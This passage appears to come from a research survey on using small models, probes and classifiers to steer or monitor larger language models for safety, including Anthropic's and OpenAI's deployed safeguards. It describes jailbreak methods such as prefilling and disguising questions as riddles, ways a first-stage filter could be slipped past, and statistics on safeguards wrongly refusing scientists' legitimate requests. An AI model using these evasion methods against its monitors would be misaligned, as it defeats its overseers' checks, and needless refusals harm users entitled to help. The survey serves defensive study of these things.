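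Some systems always pick the most probable word instead of drawing one at random. The undecided guide does no damage there, because "weekly" is still the most probable. A guide that favours the wrong word can do damage with either method. Suppose it gives "daily" a probability of 0.95, because patients take most medicines daily. The equal mix then gives "weekly" only 0.41, and the software writes "daily".

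In the ratio form, two equally ignorant small models cancel out. If both give each word a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 1 for both words and the large model's probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The same happens if both small models wrongly give "daily" 0.8. They don't make the large model's answer worse, but they wouldn't have corrected it if it had favoured "daily".

The cancellation is exact only if safety training did not change the small model's probabilities for these two words. If training moved them from 0.5 each to 0.4 for "weekly" and 0.6 for "daily", the large model's 0.9 for "weekly" would fall to 0.86, or to 0.80 with *α* = 2.

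Steering works much better when the decision needs little specialist knowledge. Suppose a burglar asks for help, and the large model starts its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.9 and "Sorry" with probability 0.1. The small model has the same probabilities before safety training, and the reverse after it: 0.1 for "Sure" and 0.9 for "Sorry". The ratio form with *α* = 1 then gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9. The small models can cause this refusal without knowing anything about locks. Steering may therefore reduce misuse harm considerably while leaving advice harm unchanged or making it worse.

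### Subtracting an unsafe model

In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) used a method related to the ratio form. They trained a model on harmful questions with harmful answers, so that it tends to begin with "Sure" where a safe model would begin with "Sorry". At each step, the method combines this model's probabilities with the main model's so that a word scores high if either model favours it, then subtracts a multiple of the result from the main model's probabilities. Separately, it uses examples of safe answers to shift the main model's activations.

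With Llama 2 7B as the main model, the share of harmful responses fell from 49.1% to 3.6% on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and from 43.0% to 6.1% on TechHazardQA, a set about technology. Most of the reduction came from subtraction, which on its own cut the shares to 5.5% and 8.9%, whereas shifting the activations alone left them at 23.6% and 45.6%.

These results do little to show whether a guide can work in a field it does not understand, because the unsafe model has the same architecture as the main one and probably knows about as much. The test questions were also easy to recognise as harmful. Banerjee and colleagues scored questions for a new test set with the Perspective API, the tool Longpre and colleagues used to filter web text. They kept only those with a toxicity score of 0.7 or higher, which would have ruled out a question about methotrexate.

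### A 1.1-billion-parameter guide for a 13-billion-parameter model

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested a guide much smaller than the models it steered. They wanted to stop prefilling, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Many models rely on their opening words to refuse, so they will often continue an answer that already begins "Sure, here is how". Wang and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to stop and refuse even after such an opening, then used it to guide larger models that lacked this ability.

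They combined the probabilities with a plain weighted average:

new probability of *x* ∝ (1 − *α*)*L*(*x*) + *αG*(*x*)

The first attempt mixed TinyLlama into Llama 2 13B at a single fixed weight. A weight high enough to stop the attack sharply lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a weight low enough to preserve the score let the attack succeed. TinyLlama is very poor at mathematics, so mixing it in pulled the larger model's correct calculations towards TinyLlama's wrong ones, much as a small model without the relevant knowledge pulls "weekly" towards "daily".

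Their solution was to change the weight during the answer. TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and the software checks them against the combined probabilities. The *match ratio* is the share of tokens in each block of seven that TinyLlama drafted and the software accepted. This ratio was higher for mathematics problems than for harmful requests, especially at the start of an answer, because both models try to solve a mathematics problem but only TinyLlama tries to refuse a harmful request.

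The software starts in a mode for ordinary requests, in which the guide's weight is 0.3 and only words near the top of both models' lists are eligible. If none of the large model's top few words are on the shared list, the software uses the large model's list instead. When the match ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, the software switches to a safety mode. The guide's weight rises to 0.8, and a word is eligible if it is near the top of either list, so that "Sorry" can be chosen even when the large model gives it a very low probability. The threshold drops by 0.1 after each block in which the mode stays the same, because the two models' predictions match more as the answer grows.

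The table gives results for an attack that supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Qwen-max, a large commercial model, judged whether the completed answers were harmful. The last column is for large models that Wang and colleagues retrained to resist the attack without a guide. They did not retrain the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Large model | Harmful answers, no guide | Harmful answers, with guide | GSM8K score, no guide | GSM8K score, with guide | Retrained instead: harmful answers / GSM8K score |
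|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3 | 26.5 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9 | 13.7 | 4.5% / 11.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6 | 22.4 | 26.7% / 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (guided by Llama 3.2 1B) | 49.8% | 5.9% | 81.8 | 75.2 | 1.5% / 10.3 |

The guide prevented most of the harmful answers in every case. Llama 2 13B also became about 29% faster, because the large model can check several drafted tokens at once. Steering reduced performance in mathematics much less than retraining did. It barely increased wrongful refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Llama 2 7B, wrongful refusals rose from 20.0% to 20.8%.

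A guide model with 1.1 billion parameters can evidently make a model twelve times its size refuse harmful requests when an attacker has prefilled the answer. The test requests came from general collections of harmful instructions, and the models already refused nearly all of them without the prefill. Llama 2 13B gave a harmful response to none of the HEx-PHI requests. The guide therefore restored a refusal that the large model was already capable of, and did not have to recognise a danger that the large model had missed.

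The mathematics results are more informative about domain competence. Even with switching, Llama 2 13B lost nearly six points, close to a fifth of its score. Wang and colleagues count this as a loss of usefulness, which is reasonable for school mathematics. In medicine, a wrong calculation can cause an overdose, so the same loss would count as advice harm. A judge that checks only whether a model complies with harmful requests would not detect it.

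In the invented methotrexate example, an undecided guide would lower the probability of "weekly" from 0.90 to 0.78 in the ordinary mode and to 0.58 in the safety mode. The answer would still say "weekly" in both modes, because Wang and colleagues had the software always pick the most probable word. Even a guide that was certain of "daily" could not change the answer in the ordinary mode, but in the safety mode the answer would change to "daily" whenever the guide gave "weekly" a probability below 0.4.

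The match ratio could also put a specialist question into the safety mode by mistake. It measures disagreement, and two models can disagree because one detects a danger or because one lacks knowledge of the subject. If TinyLlama drafts poor continuations to a question about organophosphate poisoning, the large model's words will often differ from the draft, the match ratio will fall, and TinyLlama will gain influence on a subject it handles poorly. Wang and colleagues did not test questions of this kind, and the mathematics problems did not show the effect on average. Wang and colleagues do suggest that a difference in conversational style between TinyLlama and Vicuna may explain why their method stopped fewer of the other jailbreaks on Vicuna, so disagreement can probably have causes other than danger.

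A high weight can also hide disagreement. When the researchers raised the guide's weight in the ordinary mode from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of successful attacks on Llama 2 7B rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. They attribute this to the combined probabilities matching the guide's drafts more often, even on harmful requests, which makes the software slower to switch modes.

### A guide with four million parameters

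A guide can be much smaller if it takes the large model's activations as input. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes MARA, a network with about 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each word the large model proposes. The software lists the likely next words from most to least probable and gives MARA the large model's activations for the text so far, including the candidate word. If MARA rejects the word, the software tries the next one on the list, and if MARA rejects them all, it uses the last.

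In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, MARA accepted the large model's first choice 66% to 74% of the time, and more than 95% of accepted words were among the large model's top three choices. MARA cannot introduce a word to which the large model assigns a low probability. The word that replaces a rejected one may also be no better. For example, if MARA rejects "weekly", the next word on the list may be "daily".

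MARA draws on more knowledge than its parameter count suggests. Like a probe, it uses information that the large model has already computed. It also learned what to reject from two 7-billion-parameter models, called Beaver, which scored complete answers for helpfulness and safety. MARA is therefore evidence that a small network can apply a safety preference when larger models supply the information and the training signal, but not that the network could recognise harm by itself.

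Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 26 to 34 percentage points over the unguided models, across seven large models and three sets of harmful or sensitive requests. Each gain is the share of comparisons the guided model won minus the share it lost. The balance between safety and usefulness depended on the training signal. On one set, when the signal counted only the safety score, Mistral 7B v0.3 gained 66 points in harmlessness and lost 40 in helpfulness. When helpfulness counted twice as much as safety, it gained 51 and lost 17. A guide can evidently make a model safer partly by making its answers less useful.

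### Intervening only when the guide is confident

MARA accepts or rejects every candidate word, even when it gives the two options almost equal probability. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, measured its uncertainty and found it close to the maximum for most words, on both ordinary tasks and safety tests. Because MARA rejects a word even when the probability for rejection is only 51%, much of its steering was close to random.

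They therefore added a gate, called TUSA, that decides whether to consult the guide's verdict at all. The gate calculates a confidence score from the probabilities *a* of accepting and *r* of rejecting:

*C* = log 2 + *a* log *a* + *r* log *r*

*C* is 0 when the two are equal and about 0.69 when the guide is certain. The gate multiplies *C* by *S*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. This keeps the guide from intervening on words such as "the" and "of". The guide intervenes if the score, *C* × *S*, reaches a multiple of the average score over the last ten words. Otherwise the software keeps the large model's word.

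Zhu and colleagues tested TUSA with MARA as the guide for five large models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The best settings left 27% to 67% of words under the guide's control, and the gate skipped about half the words on average. Skipping them did not noticeably speed up the answers, because the large model uses nearly all the computing time.

Each figure in the table is a net gain in percentage points, averaged over the five models from the published results. "Both" is the share of answers that were better in both helpfulness and harmlessness, minus the share that were worse in both. Zhu and colleagues count mixed results as ties. On the two general sets at the bottom, they compared TUSA only with MARA, not with the unguided models.

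| Test set | Unguided: helpful | Unguided: harmless | Unguided: both | MARA alone: helpful | MARA alone: harmless | MARA alone: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +12.7 | +6.4 | +9.6 | +12.4 | +1.0 | +6.9 |
| BeaverTails | +12.9 | +9.7 | +11.3 | +14.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 |
| HarmfulQA | +6.7 | +18.1 | +13.6 | +8.4 | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| AlpacaEval | – | – | – | +4.4 | +5.3 | +4.9 |
| JustEval | – | – | – | +8.4 | +3.2 | +5.6 |

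TUSA improved on the unguided models in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its gains over MARA alone on the three safety sets came mainly from helpfulness, and harmlessness fell in 9 of the 15 comparisons. The largest improvement, 15.6 points with Mistral 7B v0.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, combined a gain of 36.2 points in helpfulness with a loss of 5.5 in harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues call this a gain in "safety preference", which is misleading. The result still suggests that constant steering by an uncertain guide had been damaging the answers. The gate repaired some of that damage, often with a small loss of safety.

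It also mattered which words the guide intervened at. On the three safety sets, TUSA did better by an average of 7.9, 12.2 and 6.0 points than a version in which the guide intervened at the same number of randomly chosen words.

### Whether confidence is a safe gate

A gate based on confidence protects the answer from an ignorant guide only when the guide is uncertain. In the methotrexate example, a guide that gives "weekly" and "daily" 0.5 each would have a confidence of 0, and the large model's choice would stand. But a guide that has learned that patients usually take tablets daily could reject "weekly" with high confidence, and the gate would not prevent this. Confidence was a weak warning of error in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how often a guide is confidently wrong in a specialist field.

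TUSA's gate also requires less confidence than its name suggests, because the threshold depends on the guide's recent scores. Suppose the guide has given verdicts of 55 to 45 on ten equally rare words. A verdict of 60 to 40 on the next word would score about four times the average and pass easily, although the guide is still far from certain. In 21 of the 25 settings that Zhu and colleagues used, the threshold was below the recent average, so every verdict in a run of 55-to-45 verdicts on equally rare words would pass there. They chose a relative threshold because the guide is so persistently uncertain that an absolute one would be unreliable.

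This may explain why confidence contributed little by itself. Without the preference for rare words, TUSA gained 0 to 4.5 points over MARA alone, depending on the threshold. With both parts in place, it gained 4.5 to 11 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from the rule favouring rare words.

That rule is a poor fit for medical advice. Zhu and colleagues list the number "5" with "the" and "is" among the words that the gate treats as harmless, while "trafficking", "atomic" and "racist" get high scores. Doses are given in numbers and common words, which the gate would tend to leave unchanged. This would prevent a guide model without medical knowledge from altering a correct dose, but it would also prevent one with that knowledge from correcting a wrong dose. Zhu and colleagues recognise a similar problem with "not" and "never", and argue that high confidence can make up for a low rarity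 score. The high-scoring words mostly signal a sensitive topic, so a physicist's question about atomic spectra might trigger more intervention than a patient's question about tablets.

The evaluation could not have revealed any of this, because the three safety sets contain general harmful requests and do not test whether specialist advice is correct. The two Beaver models used as judges had also supplied MARA's training signal, so the guide had been trained to score well with them. This casts more doubt on the comparison with unguided models than on the comparison with MARA alone, where both systems used the same guide.

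Zhu and colleagues checked the judges against volunteer researchers at their institution, who rated 100 answers. Beaver agreed with the volunteers 87% of the time on harmlessness and 81% on helpfulness, about as often as GPT-4o did (91% and 79%). When GPT-4 rescored the comparison behind the 15.6-point improvement, the improvement was 17.6 points and the loss of harmlessness was smaller. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the Beaver models. However, the paper does not describe the volunteers as specialists, and a 7-billion-parameter judge without a reference would probably miss the same dosage errors that judges missed in earlier experiments.

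A more informative test would measure specialist answers before and after steering. A researcher could use Rathi and Radford's method to train a small model without medical text, give it safety training, and then use it to guide a larger model that knows medicine. The researcher would count how many correct doses become wrong and how many wrong doses become correct. Repeating the test with the geometric mix, the ratio form and a confidence gate would show which of them limits the damage from the guide's ignorance. Comparing the results with those from a small guide trained on medical text would show how much protection depends on the guide's own knowledge.

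### Supervising a larger model during training

A small model can also influence a larger one earlier, by labelling its training data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made this idea prominent in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and added an incentive for GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. On language tasks, it typically performed close to GPT-3.5, far above the model that supplied its labels. These models are all old now. Zhu and colleagues cite two extensions from 2025, one that applies the idea to training on preferences between answers and one that uses it to improve the robustness of models that handle images.

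The large model can do better than its supervisor because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and mainly learns from the labels which task to perform. Whether this would work for safety judgement in medicine probably depends on the supervisor's errors. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones, as they are in steering. If a small model labels weekly and daily methotrexate at random, its mistakes have no pattern to learn, and the larger model may fall back on what it knows. If the small model always approves "daily", the larger model may learn that mistake.

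In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) use "weak" to describe supervision by automatic labels instead of human ones. They used their method, Self-MOA, to train models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Two larger models scored the answers, a guard model with 8 billion parameters for safety and another with 13 billion for helpfulness. The experiment therefore tests whether safety training can work without human labels, not whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

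The researchers first removed the small models' existing safety training by training them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. Then, over 15 rounds, they generated new harmful requests, disguised their intent, collected several answers to each and had the supervisors score the answers. Each time they had about a thousand pairs of better and worse answers, they trained each model on them, giving safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01.

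On harmful requests, the models' safety scores improved by an average of 41.2% from this artificially unsafe starting point. They were also 17.1% safer than models trained on about 70,000 preferences from a human-labelled collection, despite using between a sixth and an eleventh as much data. Helpfulness fell by 9.4% on harmful requests and by 4.1% on harmless ones. Human annotators preferred Self-MOA to the models trained on human labels, by 7.9% for safety and 2.7% for helpfulness.

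The final evaluation used one weaker model, a scorer built on a version of GPT-2 (2019), to rate the answers for helpfulness. It may be able to distinguish a cooperative answer from a refusal, but it is unlikely to judge technical advice correctly. Saha and colleagues say that the safety gains hold only under the automatic evaluators' definition of safety. The requests covered hate speech, physical danger and other general harms, so a model trained this way would also miss whatever its supervisors miss in a specialist field.

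## Deployed safeguards and ways to supply the missing competence

A small checker can be useful in a field where it lacks expertise if it only has to pick out cases for closer review. In *staged checking*, a filter that needs little compute reads all the traffic and lets through whatever is almost certainly safe. The rest goes to a stronger model, which decides what to block. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built such safeguards, mainly to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons.

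The method saves money because little traffic reaches the second stage. If the filter costs *a* per exchange, the stronger model costs *b*, and the filter sends on a share *s* of the traffic, then

average cost = *a* + *s* × *b*

Suppose the filter adds 1% to the cost of running the main model, and the stronger checker would add 25% if it checked every exchange. If the filter sends only 5% of exchanges to the checker, the total added cost is 1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 2.25%.

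A false flag by the filter only leads to a second check by the stronger model, so the developer can set a very low threshold for flagging. But the stronger model never receives the harmful exchanges that the filter misses, so nothing later corrects those errors. If the filter sends on 95% of harmful exchanges and the stronger model catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

In the made-up example with 1,000 answers, a second stage with the missing facts could clear the 360 harmless answers that the most cautious judge flagged. But the filter has to flag answers it lacks the knowledge to judge, and "10 mg by mouth, daily" looks ordinary enough to pass. A filter that sent on every medical answer would catch it, but in a medical service it would send on everything and no longer reduce the second stage's work. Staged checking therefore works better for rare, recognisable subjects such as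 pathogens than for errors in everyday advice.

### Anthropic's search for a cheaper monitor

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a safeguard against jailbreaks. Large models generated synthetic training examples from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and restricted content. Smaller models trained on these examples served as the checkers, so much of the specialist knowledge came from the constitution and the larger models. The safeguard refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and increased the compute needed to run the main model by 23.7%.

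Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for ways to reduce that overhead. They trained several kinds of checker on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The checkers read only the prompt. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. Many of the harmless test prompts came from OR-bench, which has a high proportion of prompts that sound dangerous but are not.

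The ordinary solution is a separate small model, and the researchers trained four sizes. They also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model, so that the checker shares all the earlier computation. The cheapest option was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. They tested three versions:

- The *mean probe* reads the average activations over the whole prompt.
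- The *moving-average probe* scores every token, and each new running score is half the current token's score plus half the previous running score. The highest running score counts.
- The *suffix probe* adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token.

Averaging scores over all tokens works badly on long prompts. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a dangerous passage of ten tokens, and a probe scores those ten at 1 and all the others at 0. The average is only 0.01, but the moving-average probe's running score reaches 0.999 by the end of the passage.

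The researchers compared the checkers by plotting the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged and measuring the area under the curve. They included only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because the area under the full curve would mostly reflect rates that no developer would accept. They put these rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

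| Checker | Added cost (% of the main model) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1* | Worse than the smallest separate model |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1* | Between the second and third separate models |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Between the second and third separate models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25* | About level with the largest separate model |
| Separate models, smallest to largest | 0.6, 2, 9, 25 | Used for comparison |

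The costs marked with an asterisk are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. Retraining more than one layer did not consistently improve results.

The single retrained layer also performed as well on the test as separate models that had fitted the training material much more closely. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the larger model underneath, which seems to help the checker with examples unlike those it learned from. This supports the idea that a checker can use a larger model's competence, but that competence may not be in biology. Many of the test prompts were in cipher, in other languages or inside jailbreak templates, and a large model may be better at reading disguised text.

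In the staged version, the second stage was always a checker as large as the main model. The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer were the best first stages, and both cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The probe did best when total compute was limited to less than 5% of the full-size checker's, because it left more for the second stage. According to the compute formula, at a limit of 5%, the probe uses 0.1% and leaves 4.9%, enough to send about one prompt in twenty to the full-size checker. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough for about one prompt in 133.

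At some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the full-size checker alone. The two checkers made different mistakes, so the first cleared some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. The study did not include attacks aimed at these checkers. If an attacker learns how to make a prompt look harmless to the probe, the stronger model never checks it.

### The system built for live traffic

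Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the next version against people trying to break it. They began with a weakness in the original design, in which one checker read the user's prompt and another read only the answer. An attacker could scatter a question across the functions of a computer program and have the main model reassemble it, or have the model answer in coded language. In their example, a riddle about "winter's breath" stands for a question about hydrochloric acid. A checker that sees only the answer would see something like a fairy tale, even if it knew a lot of chemistry.

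Their remedy was to show the prompt and the answer together to the existing prompt checker, with no special training. As in Ghafouri's experiment with hospital records, the problem was missing evidence.

These disguises also give the attacker less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly when they were asked without a disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks.

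The researchers paid outsiders to find a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a strategy as high-risk if it worked on more than five questions. It worked on a question if the answer earned at least half as many points on a checklist as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Cost relative to the first | High-risk attacks found | Live traffic refused |
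|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One checker for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first two-stage system sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage. The small first-stage model still accounted for 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe on the main model removed nearly all of that compute. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, where a checker built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks them. The verdict weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the Haiku checker's at 0.45. The main model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even the second stage uses a smaller model than the one it guards.

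On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than a separate checker a third of Haiku's size and almost as well as the Haiku checker. Combining Haiku with the probe worked better than combining it with the smaller checker, because the probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's. The probe therefore seems to detect something in the main model's activations that a separate checker misses when reading the text.

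A probe that works while an answer is still being written has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin identically and only one turn harmful later, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. A position with a score of 5 then counts about 22,000 times as much as one with −5. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

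The counts of successful attacks are too small to rank the systems. The earlier two-stage system's rate would have produced between one and two high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, so finding one does not indicate improvement. The original design's rate would have produced about four, but if the attempts were independent, chance alone would reduce that to one or none roughly one time in nine. The reduction in compute is much clearer, and it came with no visible loss of protection.

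Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that fall came with the new version of the original design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073% without the probe or the staging. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage system before it. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system, but experts outside the paid programme found such strategies against the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

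### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

Anthropic trained its first stage to look for attempts to get harmful content, whereas OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise a topic. OpenAI described this safeguard in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software. The fast classifier decides whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides where the answer falls in a written classification of biological risks, and so whether the user may see it.

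| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Examples resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology cases, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures, which gives 80%, does not give the share of dangerous requests the whole system catches, because OpenAI measured the stages on different material. The second test deliberately included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier monitor, so the monitor would probably catch more of the ordinary dangerous requests. Because the tests differed, the second stage's lower recall is also only weak evidence that judging requests within a field takes more knowledge than recognising the topic.

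More than a third of the monitor's flags on these cases were wrong, even though it was a reasoning model with a detailed written policy. OpenAI had chosen to favour recall and acknowledges that the safeguard will sometimes block safe uses. As another barrier, OpenAI had trained the main model to avoid dangerous biology answers, which it did on 87.9% of the prompts from experts trying to trick it.

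Later models kept the general arrangement. OpenAI put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same risk category for biology and chemistry as ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends that category to all three GPT-5.6 models. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that a fast classifier scans every GPT-5.6 conversation for sensitive subjects. The security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor the activations of the two larger models. If these classifiers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. OpenAI says the August 2026 versions have the same safeguards.

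SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside evaluation, found that the largest of the three models refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. According to SecureBio, the best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's own training with safeguards around it. The test counts refusals, so a low refusal rate could mean that the system failed to recognise the danger or that its policy allowed an answer.

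### What a probe can borrow

A probe offers a way around the coupling argument because it can use what the main model has already computed about a text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with models that read only the text, using both to check answers from Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers set each threshold on one set of answers, aiming for 5% false flags on complete answers, then measured the results on another set. They also tested the monitors while answers were still being written. The table gives the share of harmful answers caught, then the share of safe answers flagged.

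| Monitor | AUC, complete answers | Complete answers | During writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% / 19.0% | 90.8% / 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% / 12.2% | 91.3% / 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.995 | 98.3% / 6.2% | 57.5% / 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 0.996 | 96.8% / 5.6% | 94.8% / 5.8% |

On complete answers, a guard model with 4 billion parameters beat every probe, although the probes could draw on a model eight times as large. The probes' thresholds also transferred poorly, and the mean probe flagged 19% of safe answers, nearly four times the target rate. While answers were still being written, the rolling probe and the guard performed about equally, with balanced accuracies of 94.8% and 94.5%, but the guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation.

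The answers in this test involved general harms, which a 4-billion-parameter guard can recognise without help. The larger model's knowledge could matter more in a specialist field, but Guan and colleagues did not test that. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

One experiment showed that a monitor can keep working after the main model's own safety training has worn off. Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to be safe, then trained it further on harmless material, after which jailbreaks succeeded half the time. Blocking the answers that a probe flagged cut the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the activations of a separate 32-billion-parameter model, so a larger model was checking a smaller one.

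*Prefix probing* borrows the main model's judgement without reading its activations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compared how likely a model is to begin its answer with a refusal or with an agreement:

harm score = average log-probability of refusal openings − average log-probability of agreement openings

The model has already processed the request to answer it, so scoring a few short openings adds only 3 to 15 milliseconds. The choice of openings matters a great deal. Qwen3 8B's AUC was 0.30 with handwritten openings, which is worse than guessing, and 0.84 with openings found by an automatic search.

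Yang and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the prompts were harmful, and treated the result as the limit of what the model could recognise. Across eight models, the F1 of prefix probing was between 91.5% and 101.5% of this limit. It slightly exceeded the limit on three models, so the limit is not strict, but the method depends on the main model's own judgement. The best average F1 for prefix probing was 86.1, compared with 85.6 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

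The harm score from prefix probing measures how ready a model is to refuse, which can differ from whether it recognises harm. Chu and colleagues found that models often translated hateful texts that they could recognise as harmful when told to check. Prefix probing could miss such cases. On WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, the three models that Yang and colleagues compared with dedicated guards scored between 80.8 and 82.1, while the Qwen3Guard models scored between 88.4 and 89.7. The same problem may explain this gap, because a jailbreak works by making a refusal less likely and so also lowers the harm score.

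A probe cannot supply a fact that the main model lacks. A model that mistakes methotrexate for a daily drug has nothing in its activations to mark a daily dose as wrong. Similarly, probes on Rathi and Radford's smallest filtered models could identify medical text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Probes may be more useful when a model has the fact but fails to use it. When Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the daily refill, it very probably had the information that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly, and a probe might have found some trace of the conflict. Researchers could test this by training a probe on dosing errors that the model makes in long records but corrects when asked directly.

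### Working scientists and trusted access

The refusal rate can be much higher among biologists than the overall 0.05%, as with the chemists in the earlier university example. Scientists seem to get more than their share of false flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate checkers did.

OpenAI's testers also reported that ChatGPT agent was sometimes unnecessarily cautious about safe biology. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous answers out of it, and they described this problem in 25 of their 179 submissions. The testers chose what to submit, so these figures don't give a rate of false flags.

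Some refusals of legitimate work are deliberate. OpenAI counts substantial help with designing, modifying or growing any self-replicating biological agent as high-risk, even when the purpose is a vaccine. A monitor that blocks a vaccine researcher under this rule has applied the policy correctly, so more knowledge of biology would not change the outcome.

Better training can remove some of the other false flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trained a small open guard on pairs of prompts that share a subject and vocabulary but differ in purpose. It reports that the 0.8-billion-parameter version flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send exactly the same question. In Xu's terms, the total variation distance is then zero, and no checker can tell the two apart from the text alone.

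*Trusted access* avoids this problem by adding information about the user. In 2025, OpenAI planned a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. OpenAI would review each customer's security, biosafety controls and intended use. Approved customers would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the system would still block help with weapons.

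OpenAI has taken a similar approach to security research. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a group of testers, and later to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

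Vetting moves part of the safety judgement from the checker to the people who approve customers. OpenAI acknowledges that the biology scheme's safety depends partly on the participants' own controls. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large laboratories do, and those who don't qualify would still face the ordinary safeguard.

### Explanations from a stronger model

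A stronger model can also help a weaker judge by explaining what is wrong with an answer. In *critique*, one model points out possible errors, and in *debate*, two models argue for opposite conclusions while the judge decides between them. This helps most when the explanation gives the judge something to check. A critic who objects to "10 mg daily" can quote the prescribing guide, so the judge only has to compare two short texts. When the judge cannot check the explanation, a fluent wrong argument may persuade it as easily as a right one. In Ghafouri's experiment, seeing the agent's reasoning made judges worse at noticing misreported values. A critic can also lack the necessary knowledge, like the challenger in *Trust but Verify*, whose accuracy fell to near chance on the harder set of questions.

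### What live traffic cannot reveal

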